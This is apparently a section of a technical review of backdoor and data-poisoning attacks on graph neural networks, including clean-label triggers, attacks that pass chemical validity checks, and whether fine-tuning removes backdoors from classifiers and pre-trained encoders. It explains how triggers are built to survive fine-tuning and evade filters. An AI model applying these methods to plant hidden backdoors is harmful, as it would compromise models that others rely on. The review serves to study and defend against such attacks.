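All the attacks described so far give poisoned examples a false label, which pushes the model to learn the trigger. If a node looks like class A but is labelled B, the model can fit it only by using something unusual about it, such as the trigger. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned node does belong to class B, and its ordinary features and neighbours already explain the label, so the model can fit it without learning the trigger.

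The usual classification loss shows the size of the difference. For one example it is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the supplied label. Suppose the score of the target class is a weighted sum of features, and the trigger contributes a feature of size s. A step of training then raises the trigger's weight in proportion to

(1 − p) · s

A relabelled node from another class might start with p = 0.01, which gives a push of 0.99s. A typical target-class node might have p = 0.99, which gives a push of 0.01s, 99 times weaker. A target-class node that is hard to classify, with p = 0.5, gives 0.5s. Clean-label attackers therefore do best to put their triggers on target-class nodes that are hard to classify. Early in training, p is low for every node, so even typical nodes teach the model something about the trigger, but this stops once the model has learned the features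 that normally identify the class.

The earliest clean-label result on graphs did not need this refinement. Xu and Picek (2022), in *Clean-label Backdoor Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, took the random subgraphs of the 2020 attack and inserted them only into graphs that already had the target label, at a poisoning rate of 10%. On two sets of molecules the results were:

| Dataset | Model | ASR | Loss of clean accuracy |
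|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG (mutagenic or not) | GCN | 87.83% | 0.16 points |
| MUTAG | GIN | 84.86% | 2.24 points |
| NCI1 (active against cancer cells or not) | GCN | 98.47% | 0.88 points |
| NCI1 | GIN | 97.62% | 1.01 points |

This surprised them, because the same simple approach had failed on images. They suggest that a GNN classifies a graph by recognising characteristic substructures, and learns the trigger as one of those for the target class even when the others would be enough. That may be right, but they don't report how often a clean model assigns the target label to the same triggered molecules. In the 2020 experiments that figure was as high as 52%, so some of these successes might have occurred without the poisoning.

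The approach did much worse on node classification. Zhang, Ma and Dai tested Xu and Picek's random triggers with a GCN and found an ASR of 18.22% on Cora and zero on Flickr. A likely reason is that a trigger in a molecule overwrites existing links, which destroys some of the evidence for the true class, while a trigger attached to a node leaves all of that node's original neighbours in place. Without false labels, UGBA did better, at 68.32% on Cora and 66.49% on Flickr, but that is still about 30 points below its usual results.

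In *Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task*, Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2025) rank the nodes in the target class by how uncertain a surrogate model is about them, and favour nodes with few links so as to disturb fewer neighbours. The trigger is a fixed set of values for a few of the node's own features, so the attack adds no nodes. They report an attack success rate of 96.94% on Pubmed after poisoning 0.5% of the data. Against GraphSAGE models, the success rate reached 100%, and clean accuracy fell by at most half a percentage point.

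It is unclear how much of the attack's success comes from a backdoor. Xia and colleagues tune the trigger to raise the target-class confidence of a surrogate model trained only on clean data. A pattern that pushes one clean model towards the target class may well push others the same way, which would make the trigger partly an adversarial example. Fine-tuning probably would not remove that part of the effect.

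Zhang, Ma and Dai also poison uncertain nodes, but their attack, BA-Logic, directly targets which nodes influence the surrogate's predictions. For each triggered node, they calculate how sensitive the target class's score is to small changes in each nearby node. They penalise the trigger generator unless the trigger nodes' combined influence exceeds that of the clean neighbours by a set margin. The trigger thus becomes the main basis for predicting the target class, even though other good evidence for that class is available.

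BA-Logic had an attack success rate (ASR) between 94.88% and 100% in all twelve combinations of four networks (Cora, Pubmed, Flickr and the OGB network) and three victim models (GCN, GAT and GIN). With a GCN on Cora, the ASR was 98.52%, and the backdoored model's clean accuracy was 83.59%, compared with 83.78% for a clean model. The ASR was also at least 93.71% on four networks that lack homophily, meaning that their linked nodes tend to differ.

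Some of the other findings fit the theory of message passing. Graphs with a higher average degree needed a larger margin, since more clean neighbours dilute the trigger. Models that sample only some of a node's neighbours, such as GraphSAGE, were slightly harder to attack, probably because the sample sometimes misses the trigger.

An attacker therefore does not need false labels, though an attack without them must be more sophisticated. This also means that a defender cannot ensure a set is clean by checking labels alone. An expert could confirm that every label is correct and still pass on nodes with triggers attached, and fine-tuning on those nodes would reinforce the backdoor.

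### Other training methods and several target classes

The attacks above assume that the victim trains a classifier directly on labelled nodes, but many victims now use other methods. In contrastive learning, a model first learns representations without labels, by training to produce similar representations for two altered copies of the same node. In prompt learning, the victim keeps a pre-trained encoder fixed and learns a small set of inputs that adapt it to a new task.

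*Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* tested what happens when the attacker guesses the training method wrong. On Pubmed, GTA's triggers had an ASR of 88.8% against an ordinary GCN, but only 31.5% against the contrastive model GRACE and 21.3% against the prompt-based model GraphPrompt. UGBA and DPGBA reached 38.2% and 19.6% against GraphPrompt. Pubmed has three classes, so these results are close to what random guessing would give. However, GraphPrompt's clean accuracy was only 43.3%, so the comparison does not show that a good prompt-based model would be safe.

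CP-GBA, the attack proposed in the same paper, does not use a trigger generator. It collects real subgraphs from around members of the target class, keeps a few representative ones, and refines them against a surrogate model that uses prompts. To poison a node, the attacker attaches the stored subgraph most similar to it. The paper reports a higher ASR than earlier attacks across all three training methods. Because the triggers start as real subgraphs from the target class, even a clean model may respond to them, as with DPGBA.

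*BadImplant* (2026) plants several triggers in one graph classifier, each leading to a different target class. It adds the triggers to a graph instead of replacing part of the graph. On five datasets, the attack had a high attack success rate (ASR) for every target class and little effect on clean accuracy. A defender who finds and removes one trigger and sees its ASR drop to zero may therefore have left the others in place.

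### How far the results carry over to practice

An attacker on a real system must get nodes and sometimes labels into the training data, and experts disagree about how hard that is. Dai and colleagues argued in 2023 that false labels are easy to supply where labels come from user reports. Zhang, Ma and the same Dai say changing labels is often impractical, for example on Twitter, which keeps its fake-account labels in a protected internal system. Both can be true because platforms collect labels in different ways. Both groups agree that registering fake accounts and linking them to real ones is easier than altering other people's accounts. The feature triggers of Xia and colleagues require the attacker to edit existing nodes, so they are less practical where those nodes belong to someone else.

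Most of the node-classification attacks also assume that the attacker can read the victim's training graph before training begins. This is plausible for a public social network that anyone can crawl, but much less so for a bank's payment records, where an attacker can see little beyond their own accounts. No experiment described here measures how much the ASR drops when the attacker sees only a small part of the graph.

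Data from a particular field must also obey that field's rules. An atom can form only a limited number of bonds, but a graph attack can add any number of edges. In *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that chemists' software normally checks each molecule before it is given to a model. They define a minimal version of this check, called ChemGuard. Each record contains a graph and a text string that describes the same molecule. ChemGuard accepts a record only if the string describes a chemically possible molecule and the graph rebuilt from the string matches the one submitted.

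They then ran four existing attacks, including GTA, UGBA and DPGBA, on four sets of molecules with 10% of the training data poisoned. To make the test fair, they first adapted the attacks to search for chemically possible places to attach their triggers, but only 5% to 26% of the poisoned molecules passed the check. On the dataset on whether molecules cross the blood–brain barrier, 8% of GTA's poisoned molecules passed, which cut the actual poisoning rate from 10% to about 0.8%. Triggered test molecules had to pass the same check, and each one that failed counted as a failed attack.

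| Prediction task | ASR of the four attacks, no check | ASR of the four attacks, with check | ASR of ChemBack, with check | Clean accuracy with ChemBack (clean model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood–brain barrier | 61–73% | 46–54% | 69% | 81% (86%) |
| BACE enzyme inhibition | 48–83% | 13–27% | 99% | 71% (72%) |
| Side effects | 50–86% | 45–53% | 99% | 61% (63%) |
| Toxicity | 43–97% | 17–25% | 82% | 96% (97%) |

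The check removed most of the apparent success on enzyme inhibition and toxicity. On toxicity, for example, UGBA's ASR fell from 97% to 23%. The drop was smaller on the other two tasks, but the remaining success there may not come from a backdoor. A clean model already gets 37% of the side-effect predictions wrong, and many of those errors would count as successful attacks. GTA's ASR of 54% on the blood–brain barrier task means that at least 54% of its triggered test molecules passed the check, which is hard to reconcile with only 8% of its poisoned training molecules passing it.

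Nguyen and colleagues designed the ChemBack attack, in the fourth column, to pass the check. It attaches a small chemical group to an atom with room for another bond, so the result is always a possible molecule. It gives priority to candidates that share many substructures with molecules of the target class. Dropping this criterion changed the ASR by less than one point, so the resemblance serves mainly to hide the poison from later filters. The attacker needs no surrogate model. ChemBack's ASR also stayed fairly stable when the team lowered the poisoning rate to 5% and 1%.

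The attack was easier to notice on the blood–brain barrier task, where it lowered clean accuracy by five points. It also relies on false labels, so a laboratory could discover the tampering by repeating the measurement on a poisoned molecule, if the molecule can be made. ChemGuard does not test whether the molecules can be made or whether repeating the measurements would expose the tampering, and Nguyen and colleagues list synthetic accessibility and expert review among the practical filters it leaves out.

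Chip design has a comparable constraint, because an altered circuit must still work. Engineers use GNNs to search designs for hidden malicious circuitry and stolen components. *GRAFT* (2026) attacks these detectors with small subgraphs, which it converts into logic blocks that leave the circuit's function unchanged. Xi and colleagues tested a similar constraint on Android call graphs, which record which functions in an app call which others. They required the altered graphs to correspond to valid programs and found GTA about as effective with this constraint as without it.

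Validity checks stop attacks that ignore the rules of a field, and they add little work because the software often runs them anyway. They do much less against an attacker who knows the rules. Published success rates for molecules are probably too high in studies that let the attack produce chemically impossible molecules, but the ChemBack results show that attacks can still work when the molecules are valid. Validity checks protect social networks less, since almost any pattern of friendships is possible.

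All of these results come from researchers attacking their own models on benchmark data. To support the claim of a practical threat, the papers describe scenarios, such as false reports on a social network or criminals disguising their transactions, but no cases of a graph backdoor found in a deployed system. The experiments show that a small amount of poisoned data can be enough under the stated conditions, but not whether anyone has used such an attack. A backdoor that leaves clean accuracy unchanged would also be difficult for a victim to notice and report.

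## Fine-tuning experiments: what a small clean set leaves behind

Fine-tuning on a few clean graphs tends to weaken a backdoor without removing it. In the most direct test on graph classifiers, a GCN still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 84% after fine-tuning on a 5% clean set, and 63% after fine-tuning on a 20% set. Fine-tuning has worked better on images, but with far more clean data and much larger training steps. It is unclear how much of the failure on graphs comes from fine-tuning itself and how much from the way it was done.

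### Why clean examples barely touch the trigger

Consider a linear classifier with two inputs. The task feature x is 1 for graphs in the target class and −1 for the rest. The trigger feature z is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The model computes the score

s = a·x + b·z

and predicts the target class when s is positive. Suppose poisoned training has produced a task weight a of 3 and a trigger weight b of 6. A clean graph from the other class scores −3, so the model labels it correctly with about 95% confidence. Adding the trigger raises the score to 3, and the model is now equally confident in the attacker's answer.

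Fine-tuning moves each weight in proportion to the gradient of the loss. For one example, the usual classification loss gives

∂ℓ/∂a = (p − y)·x and ∂ℓ/∂b = (p − y)·z

where p is the model's probability for the target class, and y is 1 if the example belongs to that class and 0 if it doesn't. As in the earlier two-feature example, clean examples give the trigger weight no gradient, because they all have z = 0.

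Only weight decay still changes b, by shrinking every weight slightly at each step. With a decay of 0.0005 and a learning rate (which sets the step size) of 0.001, one step multiplies b by 0.9999995. After 1,000 steps, b is still about 5.997. The task weight a has grown to about 3.05, because a little more confidence on clean graphs still lowers the loss, so a triggered graph now scores 2.95 instead of 3. Halving b through decay alone would take about 1.4 million steps. A learning rate of 0.1 would lower b to about 5.7 in 1,000 steps and raise a to about 4.6, but the trigger would still determine the prediction.

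### What can weaken a backdoor in a real network

Real networks rarely have a weight that serves only the trigger. Their hidden units respond to mixtures of features, so some of the units that carry the trigger's signal also respond to clean graphs, and fine-tuning changes those units. Clean data may also contain weak versions of the trigger. In the linear example, suppose a tenth of the clean graphs belong to the other class and have z = 0.5. The model gives each of them a score of 0, or a probability of 50%, and the average gradient for b rises from zero to 0.025, about eight times the weight decay term. A larger and more varied clean set is more likely to include such graphs.

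But the factor (p − y) is close to zero for any example the model already classifies confidently and correctly, as a good backdoored model does with most clean data. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The Blended attack they tested uses a faint second image laid over the original as its trigger. They fine-tuned the backdoored model on 5% of the training images, all clean, for 100 epochs (passes through the clean set). The ASR fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%. In the last convolutional layer, the weights of most of the 512 units had hardly changed in size. The gradients were small throughout, and no larger for the units most involved in the backdoor than for the others.

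More clean data of the same kind may not help much. In *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024), image models fine-tuned on all the accessible clean samples still had a low loss on the attacker's labels for most attacks, meaning the backdoor still worked. Pushing the weights away from their starting values weakened it. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports a similar result for document retrieval models, where 5 to 30 epochs on 27,500 clean samples left a large gap between performance on clean and triggered queries, and training for longer did not consistently narrow it.

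### The direct test on protein graphs

In *Fine-tuning is Not Fine*, Zhang and colleagues tested plain fine-tuning against the GTA attack on PROTEINS, a dataset of 1,113 protein graphs in two classes. By default, they poisoned 5% of the training graphs with triggers a fifth the size of an average graph, or about eight nodes. They also tested a plain form of distillation, which trains the backdoored model to match the internal signals of the fine-tuned model. Before either treatment, the average ASR was 93.88% and the average clean accuracy was 74.42%. The table gives the ASR after each treatment for four sizes of clean set, with clean accuracy in brackets.

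| Model | Treatment | 5% clean data | 10% clean data | 15% clean data | 20% clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Fine-tuning | 84.37% (71.84%) | 79.72% (72.45%) | 72.09% (73.80%) | 63.42% (74.48%) |
| GCN | Distillation | 72.47% (68.44%) | 69.58% (73.16%) | 47.70% (69.74%) | 59.21% (71.84%) |
| GAT | Fine-tuning | 85.98% (69.23%) | 63.34% (72.94%) | 58.38% (72.29%) | 38.93% (72.45%) |
| GAT | Distillation | 79.46% (68.29%) | 52.02% (69.86%) | 31.58% (71.53%) | 23.49% (73.84%) |
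| GIN | Fine-tuning | 42.45% (59.65%) | 35.82% (63.61%) | 27.34% (64.87%) | 22.86% (69.88%) |
| GIN | Distillation | 41.08% (62.66%) | 30.87% (63.28%) | 23.44% (72.76%) | 20.95% (69.06%) |

According to the paper's abstract, reducing the ASR below 25% takes 20% clean data with fine-tuning and 15% with distillation. At those amounts, only GIN's ASR falls below 25%. GAT's does with distillation on 20% clean data, and GCN's never does. GCN's ASR after distillation rises from 48% to 59% as the clean set grows from 15% to 20%, so some of the differences in the table are probably noise.

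Part of the fall in GIN's ASR may be due to damage to the model. The larger class in PROTEINS has 663 graphs, so a model that always predicted that class would have an accuracy of 59.57%, and an ASR of zero because the attacker's target is the smaller class. With 5% clean data, GIN was about as accurate, at 59.65%, although it still gave the target label to 42% of triggered graphs and so was not simply predicting one class. In another experiment in the same paper, a backdoored GIN had an accuracy of 73.25% under the same attack before any defence, so fine-tuning on the smallest clean set seems to have lowered accuracy by about 14 points. With 20% clean data, accuracy had recovered to 69.88% and the ASR had fallen further, which looks more like a real repair.

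Fine-tuning may even have removed GIN's backdoor completely. A clean model with 74% accuracy that made errors equally often in both classes would have an ASR of 26%, which is higher than GIN's 22.86%. Complete removal can't be confirmed because the comparison includes no clean model, but a 26% baseline could not account for GCN's 63%.

As the clean set grew, GAT's ASR fell from 86% to 39%, a much larger drop than GCN's. This fits the earlier point that fine-tuning can lower the attention a GAT gives to the trigger, whereas the graph fixes a GCN's neighbour weights. However, one attack on one dataset is not enough to confirm that this explains the difference.

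### How many graphs, and how many steps

The clean sets are smaller than their percentages suggest. The paper defines the clean share as a fraction of the whole dataset, which would make the four sets 56, 111, 167 and 223 graphs. Elsewhere it describes the share as a fraction of the test data, which is a fifth of the dataset, and this would make them only about 11, 22, 33 and 45 graphs. Under the first definition, the largest clean set would take up the entire test split, leaving no unseen graphs to test on.

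The amount of training also matters. For their own repair method, GraphNAD, Zhang and colleagues fine-tune for 10 epochs with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 64 graphs. They give no separate settings for the comparison in the table. If they used the same settings there, fine-tuning would take 10 steps with 56 graphs, which fit in one batch, and 40 steps with 223 graphs. The model would then get four times as much training as well as four times as much data, and readers could not tell from the table which of the two lowered the ASR.

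Ten steps of that size should hardly move the weights, so GIN's large change is surprising. The comparison may have used other settings, or the cause may be batch normalisation, which GIN models commonly use. It rescales each unit using running averages of its activity. With ordinary settings, ten steps replace about 65% of the old averages, even if the weights don't change. Averages taken from a few dozen graphs could disrupt both the backdoor and the model's normal behaviour.

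A second result in the paper also amounts to a test of fine-tuning. When the team switched off both of GraphNAD's distillation terms, leaving only the ordinary loss on clean graphs, the ASR was 38.66% and clean accuracy was 91.18%. The dataset is almost certainly AIDS, a set of 2,000 molecules, because accuracy on the other three never came near 90%. Undefended models on AIDS had an ASR of between 77.5% and 100%, depending on the attack, and an accuracy of about 98% or more, so fine-tuning again removed part of the backdoor and lowered accuracy somewhat.

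Both experiments concern graph classification. Zhang and colleagues leave the transfer of such defences to node classification as an open problem.

### A hundred more epochs on clean graphs

In another experiment, the defender had far more clean data. Wang, Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models*, studied models that generate molecules instead of classifying them. A diffusion model starts from random noise and turns it into a graph over many small steps. The attackers poisoned 5% of the training graphs and trained the model to associate them with a different distribution of starting noise. When generation starts from that noise, the backdoored model produces chemically impossible molecules. ASR here means the share of generated molecules that are chemically impossible, so it can't be compared with a classifier's ASR.

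To test fine-tuning, the team trained for up to 100 more epochs on only the clean training graphs. The table gives the results for their default attack on the DiGress model. The last column is the share of valid molecules when generation starts from normal noise.

| Dataset | Training molecules | ASR before | ASR after 100 epochs | Valid molecules, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QM9 | 100,000 | 100% | 99% | 97%, 100% |
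| MOSES | 1.58 million | 87% | 82% | 83%, 85% |
| GuacaMol | 200,000 | 85% | 82% | 86%, 87% |

A model trained without an attack also produces some invalid molecules, 17% on MOSES and 15% on GuacaMol, but the rates with the backdoor are far higher. On a second diffusion model, DisCo, 100 epochs of fine-tuning lowered the ASR by at most one percentage point.

This is close to the zero-gradient example. The attack keeps the trigger in the poisoned graphs through every stage of added noise, so clean training rarely, if ever, includes the inputs the backdoor depends on. More epochs then mostly repeat what the model has already learned, and a small clean set would presumably do no better.

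The backdoor also survived when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on graphs that contained the trigger but were paired with normal noise, a defence that a real defender could rarely use. With 10% of such graphs, the attack success rate was 99% on QM9, 75% on MOSES and 78% on GuacaMol. However, this attacker has unusual power, controlling both the training procedure and the starting noise.

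Fine-pruning had more effect. The defender deletes the units that are least active on clean data, in the hope that the backdoor relies on them, and then fine-tunes the rest. On QM9, deleting 20% of the units lowered the ASR from 100% to 67% without reducing the share of valid molecules. Deleting 40% lowered the ASR to 47%, but then only 55% of the molecules generated in normal use were valid.

### The case that fine-tuning is enough

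Sha, He and colleagues (2022) argue in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* that defences have become needlessly complicated. They distinguish between adapting a pre-trained image model to a new task and using a finished classifier as it is. Adaptation often removed most of the backdoor as a side effect. One classifier, pre-trained on a 100-class dataset and adapted to CIFAR-10, had an attack success rate (ASR) of 94.5% under BadNets, an attack that uses a small visible patch. After 100 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, the ASR was 22.1%.

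Fine-tuning a finished classifier is the setting closest to the protein experiment, and Sha and colleagues agree that ordinary fine-tuning often fails there. Against the Blended attack on CIFAR-10, the ASR was still 97.8% after 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001. They used the whole clean training set in batches of 256, or about 19,600 steps. That is probably many more steps than the protein experiment took, but it did not remove the backdoor at that learning rate.

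At a higher learning rate of 0.1, fine-tuning removed the backdoor within one epoch but reduced clean accuracy. The proposed method, super-fine-tuning, alternates between high rates, which disrupt the backdoor, and low rates, which restore accuracy. The learning rate repeatedly climbs from 0.0003 to 0.1 and falls back during the first ten epochs, after which it peaks at only 0.001. Against the Blended attack on CIFAR-10, super-fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 99.8% to 8.1%, about the rate expected if the model ignored the trigger and a tenth of the test images belonged to the target class.

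In the linear example, a higher learning rate did little because the gradient for the trigger weight was zero whatever the learning rate. Large steps help in a real network because they move the shared units far from their old values. The network then has to relearn what it lost from the clean data, so the size of the clean set matters most when the steps are large.

Sha and colleagues' results depend on the size of the clean set. Super-fine-tuning reduced Blended's ASR to 4.4% with 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images (10,000), but left it at 95.4% with 10% (5,000). Raising the peak learning rate to 0.3 fixed this in most cases, but on CIFAR-10 it lowered clean accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%. Their smallest clean set, at 5,000 images, had more than four times as many examples as PROTEINS has graphs. The results support the title's claim well for image classifiers with thousands of clean examples,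 but they are little evidence that fine-tuning would work for a defender with 50 graphs.

### Stronger variants and the missing tests on graphs

Zhu and colleagues wanted fine-tuning to work with less data. Their method, FT-SAM, uses sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that keep the loss low even after a small disturbance:

minimise over w: max over ε of L(w + ε)

Before each update, the method estimates which limited change to the weights would most increase the loss on the clean set, then computes the gradient at the changed weights. It allows larger changes to larger weights because units involved in a backdoor tend to have large weights.

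The next table gives results for five of the ten attacks they tried on CIFAR-10, with 5% clean data, or 2,500 images.

| Attack and trigger | ASR before | ASR after plain fine-tuning | ASR after FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, a small patch | 93.79% | 1.70% | 1.63% |
| WaNet, a slight warping of the image | 98.90% | 1.26% | 0.96% |
| Input-aware, a different trigger for each image | 98.35% | 65.85% | 1.07% |
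| Blended, a faint second image | 97.71% | 82.22% | 4.91% |
| LF, a pattern of low spatial frequencies | 99.06% | 93.89% | 3.81% |
| Average of all ten attacks | 95.71% | 38.81% | 2.47% |

Plain fine-tuning removed some backdoors almost completely and left others nearly intact, so testing only one attack could suggest either that fine-tuning works or that it fails. GTA most resembles the input-aware attack, since both generate a trigger for each input, and plain fine-tuning failed to remove that attack's backdoor.

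FT-SAM would not help in the linear example. The trigger weight's gradient is zero on clean inputs, even after FT-SAM perturbs the other weight, so the trigger weight stays the same. FT-SAM's success on images must therefore come from units that clean and triggered inputs share. Whether a graph network has enough of these units probably depends on the trigger.

The survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) describes earlier tests in which fine-tuning the feature layers, the final classification layer or both was largely ineffective. Feature shift tuning therefore gives the final layer new random weights, then trains the whole model while penalizing the final layer for resembling the old one. In the linear example, this penalty would reduce the trigger weight even though the clean data provide no gradient for that weight. The penalty may be less effective if the trigger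 activates the same features as genuine members of the target class, because the new final layer has to learn to use those features again.

Later tests were less favourable to both methods. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) tested them against six attacks with 5% clean data. On CIFAR-10, the average ASR was 2.02% after FT-SAM but 39.93% after feature shift tuning, which left BadNets at 100%. On GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes, the averages were 34.09% and 35.53%. FT-SAM left BadNets at 100% on GTSRB, compared with 2.78% on CIFAR-10. With a larger network on CIFAR-10, it left BadNets at 26.27%.

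Nobody appears to have published a test of super-fine-tuning, FT-SAM or feature shift tuning on graph networks. Zhang and colleagues cite FT-SAM but do not compare it with their own method. In *MADE*, Lin, Li and Wang (2024) list plain fine-tuning among existing defences but work without a trusted clean set because they consider collecting one too much work. They found that defences designed for images did poorly on graphs, and give dataset size as one reason. ENZYMES, one of the graph datasets they use, has 600 graphs, so a 5% clean set would contain 30.

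The image results suggest that the protein experiment was a weak test of what fine-tuning can do. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) ran two of its simpler tuning variants for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Both values are ten times those that Zhang and colleagues give for GraphNAD's fine-tuning stage. A graph network might lose much more of its backdoor with those settings. It might also lose its accuracy, as GIN did with 5% clean data, because a few dozen graphs may be too few to recover the accuracy lost to large steps. An experiment could separate these possibilities by varying the learning rate while holding the number of steps fixed, and by comparing each ASR with that of a model trained only on clean graphs.

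## Pre-trained graph models: whether backdoors survive adaptation

Adapting a pre-trained graph model with clean data is a form of fine-tuning. Backdoors in an encoder have mostly survived this step, often with an attack success rate (ASR) above 90%. Backdoors in a graph prompt have been less persistent, and in one experiment tuning on 10 examples per class cut the ASR from 65% to 5%. The experiments differ in which part of the model contains the backdoor and which parameters the user then changes, and both affect the outcome.

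### Fine-tuning an encoder and tuning a prompt

Pre-training usually needs no labels. In link prediction, for example, the encoder learns to predict which nodes share an edge. A user with plenty of labelled data can then train the encoder together with the classifier on top (the task head). With only a few labels, this often works poorly because the encoder loses much of what it learned in pre-training.

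Prompt tuning avoids the problem by freezing every weight in the encoder. The simplest prompt is a learned vector p that the user adds to each node's features x, so the encoder receives x + p. The GraphPrompt method instead multiplies the encoder's representations by a learned vector, entry by entry, just before the readout. ProG, another method, attaches a few learned nodes to the input graph. Prompts have far fewer weights than encoders. *Are You Using Reliable Graph Prompts?* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested GraphPrompt on the citation network Cora, using a 128-weight prompt with a two-layer GCN encoder of about 200,000 weights.

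A short calculation shows why the choice of parameters matters. Let s be the score that a triggered input receives for the target class, and L the loss on the clean examples. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes s by approximately

Δs ≈ − η · Σ_k (∂s/∂θ_k) · (∂L/∂θ_k)

where the sum runs over the parameters θ_k that the user trains. A parameter can weaken the backdoor only if it affects both the triggered score and the clean loss. In the earlier zero-gradient example, the trigger weight had no effect on the clean loss, so its term was zero. Freezing a parameter also removes its term. A user who tunes only a prompt leaves every weight of a backdoored encoder as it was, and can weaken the backdoor only by changing the encoder's input or the use the head makes of its output.

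### Backdoors planted in the encoder

In 2020, Xi and colleagues ran the earliest transfer tests. They used their GTA attack to plant a backdoor in an encoder, then adapted the encoder to a different task, as a user would. One encoder was a public release pre-trained on 456,000 molecules. To predict toxicity with it, they added a one-layer classifier and trained the whole model on 40% of a new dataset, or about 4,100 molecules. Afterwards the ASR was between 92.5% and 99.2%, depending on how much of the user's data the attacker had seen. Across all four pairs of pre-training and new tasks, it ranged from 91.4% to 100%. With the public encoder and the AIDS dataset, the ASR was still 94.4% when the attacker had seen only four molecules, or 0.2% of the data.

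This user had hundreds or thousands of clean examples and changed every weight, so the result counts against fine-tuning as a defence. It is also worse for the defence than the result of the protein experiment, in which 20% clean data reduced GTA's ASR on a GCN to 63%. The attackers had different access, though, since only Xi and colleagues' attacker could set the encoder's weights directly. The transfer results also give the ASR only after tuning, so they show that the backdoor survived but not how much of it tuning removed.

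GTA's attacker needs a sample from the user's task, and so does the attacker in GCBA, a 2023 attack on encoders pre-trained by contrastive learning. *Cross-Context Backdoor Attacks against Graph Prompt Learning* (Lyu, Qian and colleagues, 2024) describes how the GCBA attacker collects graphs from the target class of the later task and trains the encoder to give triggered graphs similar representations. An attacker who releases an encoder without knowing who will use it or for what can't collect those graphs.

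Lyu and colleagues designed CrossBA for this case. Its trigger is a small graph of three connected nodes. The attack trains the encoder to give any graph containing the trigger nearly the same representation as the trigger alone, and to keep this representation away from those of clean graphs. Whatever classifier the user builds later therefore tends to give all triggered graphs the same label, but the attacker cannot choose which one.

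In these tests, users froze the encoder instead of fine-tuning it, and trained a prompt and a head with 200 labelled examples per class for ProG and 100 for GraphPrompt. Lyu and colleagues changed the task between pre-training and use in five ways, such as moving from shopping networks to citation networks. CrossBA's ASR was above 87% in every case, and clean accuracy was at most six points lower than with an encoder that had no backdoor. The only countermeasure they tried was deleting edges between dissimilar nodes.

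Lyu and colleagues also argue that prompts help backdoors transfer. A good prompt makes the encoder represent the user's graphs much like the graphs it was pre-trained on, so it should also make triggered graphs from the new task resemble the triggered graphs the attacker trained on. They prove an upper bound on the backdoor's loss in the new task, and the bound falls as this resemblance grows. The bound can fall without the loss itself falling, so a lower bound on the possible damage would be more informative. But the high success rates are consistent with the argument.

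### Fine-tuning the encoder on five examples per class

*Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing fine-tuning on a small clean set. A graph foundation model is an encoder pre-trained on graphs from several fields for use in new ones. The team pre-trained each model on four datasets and adapted it to a fifth with five labelled nodes per class, which meant 35 nodes on Cora, 40 on Photo and 50 on Computers. Photo and Computers are networks of products that Amazon customers bought together. The team compared a frozen encoder with one fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.001.

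The table gives the ASR on two foundation models, SAMGPT and MDGPT, with the encoder frozen and after fine-tuning. Lyu and colleagues adapted GCBA for an attacker who does not know the later task. Their adaptation aims the trigger at the centre of a cluster of pre-training data. One version picks the cluster at random and the other picks the most isolated one.

| Attack | Model | Cora | Photo | Computers |
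|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCBA, random cluster | SAMGPT | 61.66% → 52.22% | 52.00% → 38.80% | 66.60% → 28.80%* |
| GCBA, isolated cluster | SAMGPT | 61.44% → 54.58% | 57.40% → 44.40% | 68.00% → 40.60%* |
| CrossBA | SAMGPT | 95.24% → 90.50% | 96.80% → 87.40% | 92.00% → 91.40% |
| CrossBA | MDGPT | 95.14% → 93.78% | 82.60% → 78.00% | 82.00% → 79.60% |
| GFM-BA | SAMGPT | 100% → 98.66% | 100% → 96.00% | 100% → 98.60% |
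| GFM-BA | MDGPT | 100% → 99.32% | 98.40% → 97.80% | 99.20% → 98.40% |

Luo and colleagues report that the older attacks lost between 0.6 and 13.2 points of ASR, and that GFM-BA, the new attack, lost at most 4. For the two entries with asterisks, they list losses of 6.6 and 5.6 points, but the starting figures they give elsewhere for SAMGPT imply losses of about 38 and 27 points, which are outside that range. The listed losses do match the starting figures for a third model, GCOPE, so two GCOPE results were most likely put in the wrong row. If the entries are right, however, fine-tuning removed about half of the GCBA backdoors on Computers.

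CrossBA's figures don't have this problem, and its losses are small. Several of these losses are smaller than the variation between runs, which was often more than 10 points either way. On Photo and Computers, each run tested only 100 nodes. Luo and colleagues don't report clean accuracy after fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning helped the user or changed the model much.

To measure how far the weights move, they pre-trained a two-layer GCN on the other four datasets, fine-tuned it on Cora for 500 epochs at the same learning rate, and recorded the change in every parameter. Most parameters barely moved, and a few changed substantially. This alone could explain why CrossBA survived, since a backdoor spread over many weights will keep working if fine-tuning alters only a few of them.

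GFM-BA exploits this pattern by training a small network to generate triggers. The attacker estimates which of the encoder's weights a new task would change most, adds random noise to them, and favours triggers that still work. The resulting triggers depend mainly on weights that fine-tuning leaves alone. Each term in the sum above then has at least one factor close to zero, because either the clean loss or the triggered score hardly depends on the weight. Luo and colleagues support this idea by proving that, in a network with redundant parameters, some inputs exist for which certain changes to the weights have no first-order effect on the output. They do not prove that a three-node trigger can produce such inputs or that fine-tuning changes the weights in those ways.

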